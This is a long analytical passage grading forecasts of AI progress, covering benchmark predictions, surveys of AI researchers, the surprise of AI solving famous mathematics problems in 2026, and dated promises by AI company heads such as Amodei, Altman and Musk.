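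Few of the panel's questions have reached their deadlines, but AI has already exceeded some of the forecasts for the end of 2026. The figures in this table are medians from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public | Outcome so far |
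|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 14% | – | – | At least 33% |
| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours | Reached 3 hours in April |
| Year the 80% time horizon reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 | Open |
| World capacity of very large data centres in 2030 | 92 GW | 86 GW | 83 GW | Open |

The programming forecast proved too low within weeks. The survey closed on 20 December 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33%, the level that the median expert had expected at the end of 2030. Todd gives an even higher figure, 53% by the end of 2025. But the test is very small, so the miss of 19 percentage points is less impressive than it sounds. A commenter on the institute's post pointed out that the hard set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five and the experts' 14% amounted to about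 two.

FrontierMath gives firmer evidence. In the panel's early waves, 23% of experts predicted that AI would master the benchmark by the end of 2030. Todd, who was on the panel, was more optimistic than most. He forecast a score of 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030, but AI reached 94% in September 2026.

Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and Todd found that the companies had passed that figure by July. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue and the reported figure for OpenAI in November add up to roughly $118 billion a year. However, most of the panel correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

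LEAP also asked its panellists what share of votes each scenario would get as the best match for events, and the institute at first wrongly presented these shares as probabilities. A reader objected in the comments on *Introducing LEAP* (2025) that someone who is sure a scenario will get 55% of the votes thinks it is certain, not 55% likely, to come first. The institute changed its wording after titotal, the critic of the *AI 2027* models, took up the objection.

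### Yearly predictions without probabilities

Each edition of the *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the coming year, and the next edition grades them. State of AI Report (2026) counts 69 graded predictions from 2018 to 2025, of which 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. The success rate is 48%, or 57% if the partly right ones count as half.

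These percentages are hard to compare with the contest results because the predictions don't come with probabilities. A 48% success rate would be excellent if each event had a 20% chance of happening, but poor if each had an 80% chance. The authors say they choose mostly unlikely events, which is plausible, but they also grade their own predictions. They publish a reason for each verdict, so readers can at least challenge it.

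State of AI Report often predicted a real development too soon, the reverse of the contestants' typical error. In 2018 it predicted that access to chip companies in Taiwan and South Korea would become an explicit part of the trade war between the US and China. It marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. It did best on what AI companies would build and sell, and worst on investment and geopolitics, although each of those topics had only four predictions. Some misses were too pessimistic. The report predicted that investment in humanoid robots would trail off, but its scorecard shows a rise from $1.4 billion to $3 billion in 2025.

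### Why a rise from 2% to 4% can be a large step

A benchmark score cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so it cannot follow a straight line for long. If the problems vary in difficulty, steady improvement in models produces an S-shaped curve in the score. Weak models solve only the few easiest problems. As models improve, they become able to solve most of the problems, and the score climbs quickly. It then slows down because only the hardest problems are left.

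Odds make this easier to see. The odds are the share of problems solved divided by the share not solved:

odds = p / (1 − p)

On FrontierMath, a rise in score from 2% to 4% multiplies the odds by 2.04 (from 2/98 to 4/96), and a rise from 10% to 20% multiplies them by 2.25 (from 10/90 to 20/80). Measured this way, the two steps are almost the same size, while a rise from 10% to 12% multiplies the odds by only 1.23. Todd says he had not fully appreciated this when he made his early forecasts.

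If a score starts at 2% and its odds double at each step, it rises to 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40%, 57%, 72%, 84% and 91%. A forecaster who saw the rise from 2% to 4% and drew a straight line would expect 12% five steps from the start instead of 40%.

The real scores fit the doubling pattern fairly well. FrontierMath scores rose from 2% to 40.7% during 2025, or 3.2 points a month. Adding points at that rate for nine more months gives 70% in September 2026. The odds of a correct answer doubled about five times in 2025, and continuing at that rate gives 91%. The actual score was 94%. This is only one benchmark, chosen after the result was known, and a jump like the one with o3 can make either method's forecast wrong.

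Measuring errors in odds also changes which ones look large. In 2025 the forecasters were 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 13 points too low on OSWorld. In odds, these errors are nearly equal, because each point is harder to gain when the score is close to 100%.

Hypermind's forecasts for MATH missed even though they did not assume linear progress. They were 12.7%, 21%, 31% and 52%, which rise faster each year and correspond to the odds of a correct answer roughly doubling annually. The forecasters got the shape of the curve about right but expected far too slow a pace, since the actual odds doubled almost four times in the first year. They also had little history to learn from. Sarma and colleagues note that models often reach the top of a leading benchmark within two years of its release.

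### Older trends and narrow ranges

AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Todd recalls that he often put his forecasts halfway between the faster trend and the older, slower one. This was a sensible compromise, but the faster trend continued, so his forecasts were too low.

The panel's time-horizon forecasts show how much the choice of trend matters. The 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the panel answered, so the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours required about 1.2 doublings. That takes more than eight months at METR's older estimate of seven months per doubling, but less than five at four months per doubling. Even forecasters who knew about the faster trend could be too cautious. Ajeya Cotra came third in the 2025 survey, but in *Hurtling through 2026* she concluded that by early March her January forecast for the 50% horizon had clearly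 been too conservative.

Extending the newest trend has its own risks. In response to o3, Epoch AI's reviewer expected FrontierMath scores to pass 50% by the end of 2025 and thought even 75% was not unreasonable. Both figures were too high, partly because o3's initial score came from OpenAI's own test, while Epoch AI's test gave a score closer to 19%.

Forecasters also give ranges that are too narrow, most clearly for revenue, where growth was hardest to extrapolate. Only 58% of their 80% ranges for revenue contained the result. Ranges for RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified were slightly too wide, if anything. Epoch AI later raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6%, so the share of ranges that contained the OSWorld result may be out of date.

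Steinhardt found a similar weakness among the experts in the 2022 tournament. His median forecast for the 2024 MATH score was 80.7%, close to their 80%, but he gave a 5% chance to scores above 97.5%, while they gave the same chance to scores above 95%. He credited his wider range to calibration practice and thought most novices underestimate how wide such a range needs to be.

### Experts against superforecasters

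In 2023 Steinhardt ranked the groups with Metaculus and himself at the top, followed by the tournament's experts, its superforecasters and Hypermind. He had only two results, and the tournament had asked about 2024, so he judged its forecasters against Metaculus's newer forecasts for 2024 in place of the unknown scores. By August 2023 Metaculus gave a 50% chance that the MMLU score would exceed a level that the superforecasters had given only a 5% chance of being exceeded. It gave a 30% chance that the score would exceed the level to which the experts had given 5%. Both groups looked too cautious, the superforecasters more so.

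The experts' advantage may have come partly from reading the news sooner rather than from better judgement. In the tournament's opening stage, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance to a MATH score above 55% in 2024, apparently because many had not heard that Minerva had scored 50%. Some people in the field also know results before they are published. One participant in both contests wrote that he had declined to answer the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score months before the public did.

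The three benchmark results in the tournament show how much correlated questions weaken the evidence for ranking one group above another. With each group treated as a single forecaster, the experts gave the MATH result 2.3 times as much probability as the superforecasters did, the MMLU result 3.5 times and the QuALITY result 2.2 times. If the questions were independent, these ratios would multiply to 17 to 1 in the experts' favour, and someone who began with no opinion should be about 95% confident that the experts had the better view. But all three scores rose largely because language models improved faster than expected. If that was a single surprise, the ratio is only 2 or 3 to 1, and the confidence should be about 70% or 75%.

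The five benchmarks in the 2025 survey have the same problem because, as Epoch AI notes, models that do well on one tend to do well on the others. If forecasting errors on five questions have an average correlation of 0.7 (an invented figure), a ranking based on them is about as reliable as one based on 1.3 independent questions (5 / (1 + 4 × 0.7)).

The panel gives little reason to think that superforecasters always expect slower progress than experts. The two groups agreed on most questions, and where they differed, the experts usually expected more progress. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, one superforecaster predicts 2.2% for 2027 on a question about driverless ride-hailing by assuming that growth doubles each year, while the median expert predicts 7.3%. But superforecasters expected AI to reach a time horizon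 of eight hours two years earlier than the experts did. By October 2026, Todd thought AI was on track to reach six hours by the end of the year, which suggests that the superforecasters will be closer.

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress the most and that AI experts did somewhat better. This fits the benchmark results, although he too judged several closely related questions. A planner could reasonably give experts more weight when forecasting next year's benchmark scores, and should prefer a group's median to any single member's forecast.

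So far, accuracy on these short-range questions has not shown who is right about longer-range ones. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to surpass workers by 2030 were about as accurate on the benchmark questions as people who expected it later. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between short-term accuracy in the tournament and beliefs about risks by 2100. One unresolved tournament question is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

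## Surveys of AI researchers and the surprise in mathematics

Most entrants in the forecasting contests had volunteered, whereas Katja Grace and colleagues wrote to thousands of published AI researchers and asked them to predict when AI would reach various milestones. The answers depended heavily on the wording of the questions, and the predictions about famous problems in mathematics were wrong by more than twenty years.

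### Who answers the surveys

An earlier survey shows how much the choice of respondents matters. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) surveyed about 550 people in 2012 and 2013, asking when AI would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Among the 170 who replied, the median date for a 50% chance was 2040. But 72 of them had attended conferences on AGI, and their median was also 2040. The median was 2048 for respondents from a conference on the philosophy of AI, and 2050 for both members of a Greek AI association and respondents from the 100 most cited authors in the field.

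People at the AGI conferences were also the most likely to reply, with a response rate of 65%, compared with 29% for the most cited authors. The computer scientist Toby Walsh objected in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that, of the respondents, only the 29 from the most cited group were leading experts.

Grace's team surveyed a broader group of researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports on the third round. In October 2023 the team emailed about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team first tried the survey with and without a $50 reward, then offered the reward to everyone. In total, 2,778 people responded, or 15% of those with working addresses.

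A response rate of 15% is normal for a survey this large, but it could bias the results. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to reply as the average person contacted, and authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. Grace and colleagues found that neither citations nor years in the field significantly affected the dates respondents predicted, so a more senior sample would probably have given similar answers. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected machines to outperform humans 11 years sooner than other respondents did.

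### Two ways to ask for a date

The survey's main milestone was "high-level machine intelligence", which is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of the respondents received fixed probabilities, such as 50%, and estimated how long it would take for the chance of reaching the milestone to rise to each one. The other half received fixed years and estimated the probability for each.

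The two versions give different forecasts, although they should give the same one. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the median answers from 2023.

| Milestone | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Chance within a given number of years |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task | 5, 20 and 50 years | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20, 50% in 40 |
| Machines can do every occupation | 40, 70 and 100 years | 0% in 10 years, 2% in 20, 10% in 50 |

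For the question about tasks, an even chance was 20 years away in one version and 40 in the other. Nobody knows which version gives better forecasts, so Grace's team weighted them equally.

To combine the answers, the team fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points. This smooth curve gives a probability for every year. They then averaged everyone's probabilities for each year, and the survey's "median" is the year in which this average reaches 50%. A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it often cannot pass through all three points and can distort people's views. Adamczewski tried more flexible curves, but they changed the overall result very little.

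Averaging matters more. Suppose five researchers give the full automation of work by 2060 chances of 1%, 2%, 5%, 70% and 90%. The average is 34%, but the median is 5%, and no one's estimate is close to 34%. The real answers are split somewhat like this. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of researchers near 0% and another near 100%.

### Why the same survey gave both 2047 and 2116

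The survey asked some respondents about occupations instead of tasks. It defined "full automation of labour" as the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

| Aggregate forecast | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance, every task | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance, every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance, every occupation | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
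| 50% chance, every occupation | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the 2023 survey's dates for the two are 69 years apart. Both questions told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", so neither was meant to cover economic deployment, though Sarma and colleagues explain the later date by saying that full automation also requires it. Grace's team considers it possible that some respondents missed the instruction.

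The team also suggests other explanations. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about full automation, respondents had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, then think of an occupation that would be among the last. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of obstacles that people don't think of when asked about "tasks".

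The date of 2116 also depends on extrapolation. Half of the respondents gave probabilities for fixed dates 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, so they gave no estimate for any year after 2073. Their median probability for 2073 was only 10%, and the fitted curves extend their forecasts from there to 2116.

Adamczewski combined the two questions and used medians instead of averages, which gave a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He has very little confidence that medians are better, but his result shows how much the headline forecast depends on the method. He also found that the 2047 date had received far more publicity than the 2116 date.

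The change between surveys is more informative than either date because the questions stayed the same. Between 2016 and 2022, the date for all tasks hardly moved, while the date for all occupations moved later by 26 years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a separate survey from late 2019, gave 2060 for human-level AI. Respondents who had also answered in 2016 moved their date from 2062 to 2076, though this change was not statistically significant. In the fourteen months after the 2022 survey, which included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the date for all tasks moved earlier by 13 years and the date for all occupations by 48 years. Adding more conferences does not explain this shift, since respondents from the two original conferences gave answers very similar to those of the full sample.

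### Milestones that have come due

Grace's surveys also covered narrower tasks. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced companies could do it within a year if it chose to. The forecasts below give the year in which the chance of feasibility reached 50%.

| Task | Survey | Forecast | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2016 | About 2020 | A program called Pluribus beat top professionals in 2019 | About right |
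| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2016 | About 2022 | Robots were still much slower in 2022 | Too early |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2016 | 2026 | Chatbots could do this by 2023 | About 3 years late |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2016 | About 2050 | A model from DeepSeek beat the top human score on the 2024 paper in 2025 | About 25 years late |
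| Build a website that takes payments | 2023 | By 2028 | Coding agents can do this | About right |
| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | 2023 | 2050 | AI did so in 2026 | About 24 years late |
| Install the wiring in a new house | 2023 | 2040 | No robot can do this yet | Open |

The table covers only a few of the 39 tasks, so the number of hits doesn't measure the researchers' overall accuracy. The sizes of the errors are more informative. On essays, websites and poker, the researchers were right or off by a few years, which is respectable for forecasts made up to a decade ahead, but both of the huge errors were in mathematics.

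The 2023 respondents seem to have regarded mathematics as especially safe from automation. When they named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, more of their answers fell under "Computer and Mathematical" than under any other category, including healthcare. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for machines proving publishable theorems hardly changed, while the date for machines outperforming people at every task moved much earlier. The aggregate forecasts even put that second date at 2047, three years before machines would solve a famous mathematical problem.

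### The olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly mathematics contest for school pupils. In 2021 and 2022, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky used it to test their disagreement about whether AI would improve smoothly or in sudden jumps. Christiano, who expected smooth progress, put the chance of AI winning a gold medal by 2025 below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance at 2.3% and experts at 8.6%.

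In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-medal-level scores. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records DeepMind's score as 35 out of 42.

If we treat the two men's limits as their exact forecasts, Yudkowsky gave the result twice the probability that Christiano did. Someone who had trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky's view by 2 to 1. A failure would have favoured Christiano by only 1.1 to 1 (0.92 / 0.84), because both men expected failure. The result is modest evidence for Yudkowsky's general view, but it doesn't show that progress was sudden. DeepMind's systems had come within a point of gold the year before, though they took up to three days on some problems.

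### From contest problems to the Riemann hypothesis

Many forecasters expected AI to take much longer to solve open problems in mathematics than contest problems, which have known solutions. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences. Todd reports that their median date for AI to solve a famous open problem was about 2054. The median in the 2023 survey was 2050.

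The main example in the question was the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved the problem, but that formal validation could take several years. If the solution is correct, it came about 28 years before the median date. Under the survey's definition of "feasible", a problem that a leading company solved in September 2026 would already have been feasible by about September 2025, nine months after the survey.

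More results followed quickly. On 6 October, OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of open problems. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) counts 372 papers in the release. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November with the company's internal Claude models. The hypothesis dates from 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers, and was arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. By early December, 32 of the 100 most discussed open problems had been solved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025.

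A strict judge might not count the Riemann hypothesis result, because the survey question required AI to solve a problem "without more input from humans" and Alpöge worked with the models. That objection applies to only one of the results, and a date in the 2050s would be hard to defend even if people had guided all of them.

Other forecasters did better than the researchers but still expected much slower progress than occurred. In 2025, experts on *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gave a median chance of 60% that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. The middle half of their answers ran from 30% to 81%. Todd had given only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the breakthrough. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

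Mathematicians were surprised too. Tim Santens writes in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he had considered one of OpenAI's October results "complete science fiction". Aaronson recalls in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) that twenty years earlier even his most sceptical colleagues would have named AI solving a Millennium problem as a sign that it was time to panic. He complains that people now choose a harder milestone each time AI reaches one. Planners who use such a milestone as a warning should therefore decide beforehand what they will do when AI reaches it.

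### Why the economy did not keep pace

Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on the wider economy by now, although they slightly underestimated how much people would use it. Todd reports that AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, compared with a typical forecast of 4%. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue exceeded expectations, but at roughly $118 billion a year it is only about 0.1% of world output.

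One explanation for the contrast is that programs can check many mathematical answers automatically. Software such as Lean can also verify every step of some proofs. Developers train models by rewarding correct answers, so automatic checking lets them give a model an enormous amount of practice without asking an expert to mark each attempt.

Checking also helps after training. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. After 500 attempts, the chance of at least one correct proof is

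1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ = 99.3%.

A model that nearly always fails becomes a reliable problem solver if software can pick out the correct proof from its 500 attempts, but it is almost useless if a person has to read them all. Business strategies are even harder to check, because the only real test may be to try one and wait several years.

Results in other fields support this explanation. AI has improved quickly at coding and hacking, where a computer can run the program or test the attack. METR found AI much weaker at designing evaluations and judging philosophical arguments.

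Checking cannot be the whole explanation, however. If AI succeeded mainly by trying many possibilities, it should have done best at finding counterexamples, since one is enough to disprove a conjecture and is often easy to verify. But djbinder found that counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI's results on the 300 most discussed problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. AI's knowledge of the literature probably also helped. Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians who wrote to Proofs and Prompts, found that OpenAI had used a technique from his work to solve two problems he thought "could not be farther apart".

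Easy checking also doesn't explain why the forecasts were so wrong, because forecasters already knew in 2024 that proofs could be checked. Todd gives a better explanation for his own mistake. He had expected a larger gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and having new insights. The researchers who chose 2054 may have made the same assumption, which was plausible at the time because AI had produced very little new mathematics.

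Another reason for the slow effect on the economy is that a new product needs factories, permits and customers, whereas a theorem is finished once someone has proved it. Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the 372 papers. One gives a faster method for the Fourier transform, a calculation used throughout signal processing, but the improvement is far too small to matter in practice. He still expects some of the ideas to become useful once mathematicians understand them, which will take time.

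Amdahl's law applies here too. If proofs make up 5% of the work of developing a product, producing them instantly shortens the work by only 5%. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, raise the same concern about science. They studied more than half a million messages 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT, and found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's use. The scientists followed up on about a third of their requests, often to have the answer clarified, checked or revised. All three work for or with OpenAI, which would have an interest in finding larger effects.

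Planners should therefore be most suspicious of late forecast dates for work that a computer can check, such as software, hacking and parts of chip design. The surprise in mathematics is much weaker evidence about work that depends on experiments or customers. Faster progress on checkable work could still affect that other work indirectly by speeding up AI research, much of which consists of writing code and running tests that produce a score.

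## Dated promises by the heads of AI companies

The heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic about the pace of AI progress, whereas the researchers who expected AI to solve famous mathematical problems in the 2050s were too pessimistic. Todd found that the company heads were almost the only forecasters who had been too optimistic about the previous 18 months, and only slightly so. Their predictions are harder to grade than contest entries because they make them in interviews and livestreams, where they seldom define their terms or give a probability.

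### The statements and their deadlines

The two quotations from Anthropic below appear in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, an essay Ryan Greenblatt wrote in late 2025. Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) quotes Altman, and Intelligibberish's *The Prediction Reckoning* (2026) quotes Musk.

| Speaker and date | Words | Setting | Position in early December 2026 |
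|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, March 2025 | "in three to six months—where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | Council on Foreign Relations | Missed on most readings |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | Blog post on its advice to the White House | Open |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI, October 2025 | "by September of next year, we have an intern-level AI research assistant" | Company livestream | Met, by OpenAI's own grading |
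| Sam Altman, OpenAI, October 2025 | "by March 2028, we have a legitimate AI researcher" | Company livestream | Open |
| Elon Musk, xAI, May 2024 | "Next year" | Answer to a question about when AGI would arrive | Missed |

Altman introduced both of his dates with the words "we think it is plausible", which news reports often dropped.

AI Forecast Ledger, which tracks the most prominent public predictions about AI, had judged five of its 11 predictions by September 2026. Four were misses, and three of those came from Amodei, Musk and Altman. Prominent predictions tend to be bold, so these misses don't show that the three men are usually wrong. Some of the verdicts are also debatable. The ledger counts Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 as a miss, but Anthropic's Claude Code was already selling well that year.

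### Whose code, and how to count it

Amodei did not specify whose code he meant. He added that AI might be writing "essentially all of the code" within a year.

| Reading of the 90% claim | September 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Code that Anthropic's staff add to its products and systems | Probably a majority, but less than 90% | Probably right |
| Code at all the leading AI companies | Wrong | AI writes most of it, but 90% is uncertain |
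| All new code in the world | Wrong | Almost certainly wrong |

Counting scripts that people run once and throw away would raise AI's share of the code at Anthropic further. Greenblatt thought in late 2025 that the claim had not come true, though he called the situation somewhat complicated.

The "probably right" is an inference from the eightfold rise in merged code that Anthropic reported for the second quarter of 2026. It assumes that the figure is per person and that people wrote nearly all the earlier code. If they still wrote as much by hand, they would account for one eighth of the new total and AI for 87.5%. If they wrote a fifth less, AI's share would be 90%. On this reading, what Amodei predicted would happen within six months took about fifteen months at most.

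*AI Predictions Six Months Later* (Intelligibberish, 2026) says that his claim "quietly became 'at Anthropic'" after the deadline had passed. Forecasters can defend almost any claim if they choose its meaning afterwards. The narrow reading is possible here, but an audience at a foreign-policy institute is unlikely to have understood "the code" to mean one company's code.

Even if everyone agreed on what the percentage meant, it would be a poor measure of productivity. If people keep writing 100 lines a day, AI needs to write 100 lines for a 50% share, 900 for 90% and 9,900 for 99%. The share can therefore rise to 90% without people writing any less code, and a company could reach that level by having agents produce scripts that nobody needs. Redwood Research points out that Anthropic's employees reported working only 20–40% faster in autumn 2025, when AI was probably already writing most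 of their code.

### From "powerful AI" to monthly milestones

Anthropic uses "powerful AI" to mean AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of fast copies. Amodei has called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

Greenblatt noticed that the company had stated the forecast with different degrees of confidence. In the blog post it wrote "we expect", but in the advice it wrote only that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In the advice it also promised powerful AI during the current US administration, which ends in January 2029. A forecast that something "could" happen by 2027 is almost impossible to refute, so Greenblatt read the statement as a probability of about 50%, compared with his own estimate of 6%.

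He then proposed three things that powerful AI should be able to do:

- carry out all or nearly all AI research, at least as fast as people do now;
- do nearly all the remote scientific work of most research companies, taken one company at a time;
- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

If AI obviously can't do any of these at the start of July 2027, Greenblatt will count the prediction as false. That would be only weak evidence against Anthropic, because failure is just 1.9 times as likely on Greenblatt's 6% as on a forecast of 50% (0.94 / 0.5). Success would favour Anthropic by about 8 to 1, but it would come too late for anyone who needed to prepare.

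Greenblatt worked backwards from Anthropic's date for powerful AI, March 2027, to what people should see in 2026. He took the sequence of events from *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI reaches the same level of ability in September 2027. In October 2025 he judged that real events were about four months behind the scenario, so 27 months of its events would have to fit into about 17. Meeting Anthropic's date would therefore require progress about 1.6 times as fast as in the scenario.

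| Date | How much faster AI makes research engineers | Engineering tasks AI usually completes inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 times | 1.5 hours |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | One day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Two weeks |
| September 2026 | 5 times | Many months |
| December 2026 | AI needs almost no engineers | Nearly everything |
| Greenblatt's own forecast for December 2026 | 1.75 times | Nearly one day |

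Anthropic did not write or endorse these steps, so missing them counts against Greenblatt's reconstruction as well as against the company's date.

To test the last column, he also suggested halving METR's 50% time horizon, because work inside a company is messier than METR's tasks. Kinniment and colleagues put that horizon at up to 27 hours in November 2026, half of which is 13.5 hours, or a little under two working days. That is somewhat better than he had forecast but far short of the many months that the timeline called for by September.

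The middle column points to nearly the opposite conclusion. Greenblatt estimated that making engineers 10 times as fast might speed up overall AI progress by only about 70%. The *AI 2027* team took almost the same overall speedup, 1.7 times, from METR's assessment of Anthropic. If all of that speedup came through engineering, his estimate implies that Anthropic's engineers are about 10 times as fast, far above his forecast of 1.75 times and also above the timeline's 5 times. AI probably helps with other research work too, and METR's estimate is uncertain, but his forecast of 1.75 was very likely too low for Anthropic.

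The December milestone has clearly not arrived, since people at Google DeepMind were still involved in most code changes in October. Part of Anthropic's description came true on time. Amodei's essay lists proving unsolved mathematical theorems among the abilities of powerful AI, and AI did this in 2026, when most forecasters thought it was decades away.

### Greenblatt's corrections

Greenblatt had promised to move his dates earlier if progress fell between his forecast and the proposed timeline, and he did so in spring 2026. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he raised his probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

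His clearest error was about programming tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. He had expected AI's time horizon on these to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but it looked about 20 times as long, and he thought more than 100 times was plausible. In his own trials, AI did three to twelve months' worth of useful work on each of two big software projects after an hour or two of human guidance. It wrote tests, ran them and kept fixing whatever failed, so its mistakes seldom ruined the result.

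On a hard AI research problem, the same setup made between a few days' and a little over a week's worth of progress. It was poor at finding good ideas and choosing among them. Powerful AI has to do both kinds of work, so this contrast is a reason not to read the correction as conceding that Anthropic's date is right.

Ajeya Cotra's record illustrates the risk of overcorrecting a forecast. In January 2026 she forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a range from 15 to 40. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her forecast much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original median. METR had switched to harder tasks in the meantime, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but her January forecast looks more accurate now than it did in March.

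### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached Altman's first goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can "carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Altman repeated the claim on stage later that month, according to Constantin's *‘We now have an AI research intern’* (2026).

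Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI graded itself against its own goal and definition. Much of the evidence concerns how heavily researchers use AI. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for each day a person worked. Researchers were also running more experiments than ever, although the company acknowledges that its computing power had also grown.

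The success figures are less impressive. People had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, in OpenAI's figures from November, agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs the company's models.

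OpenAI has met its own definition of "intern", which allows for human direction and sets no success rate. Anyone who took the word to mean an assistant who can work alone for three days would say OpenAI missed its goal. But human interns need help too, so the company's reading is not unreasonable.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the same data to argue more broadly that forecasters greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. He calculates that at 80% success, extrapolations from METR's benchmark give task lengths 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The gap is too large to ignore, but the internal data have their own bias. Researchers may step in to save time when an agent would eventually have succeeded, and they probably give harder tasks to better agents.

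OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028 that works "under human supervision" to advance deep learning and alignment. Nobody has specified how much supervision would mean the goal had not been met. When Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, presented its target dates, he said "we absolutely may be quite wrong" about them. The dates looked aggressive in October 2025, but the *AI 2027* forecasters have since come to expect a Superhuman AI Researcher, a harder milestone, in 2027.

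### Elon Musk's successive dates

In May 2024, Musk said AGI would arrive in 2025. Late in 2024, he predicted that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025 and said he was "100%" sure it would exceed all humans combined by 2030, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026) records that in October 2025 he gave xAI's next model, Grok 5, a 10% chance of being AGI. By March 2026, he was giving the end of 2026 as his date for AGI and 2027 for superintelligence.

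A forecaster can reason well and still keep moving a date back. Someone who gives AGI a 40% chance in every year that begins without it will always name the coming year as the most likely, since the chances for the next three years are 40%, 24% and 14%. That person will also be wrong two years in a row 36% of the time. Musk might defend his record this way if he had attached probabilities to the dates he missed. The 10% he gave Grok 5 would barely count against him if the event didn't happen, whereas his "100%" for 2030 would be proved wrong.

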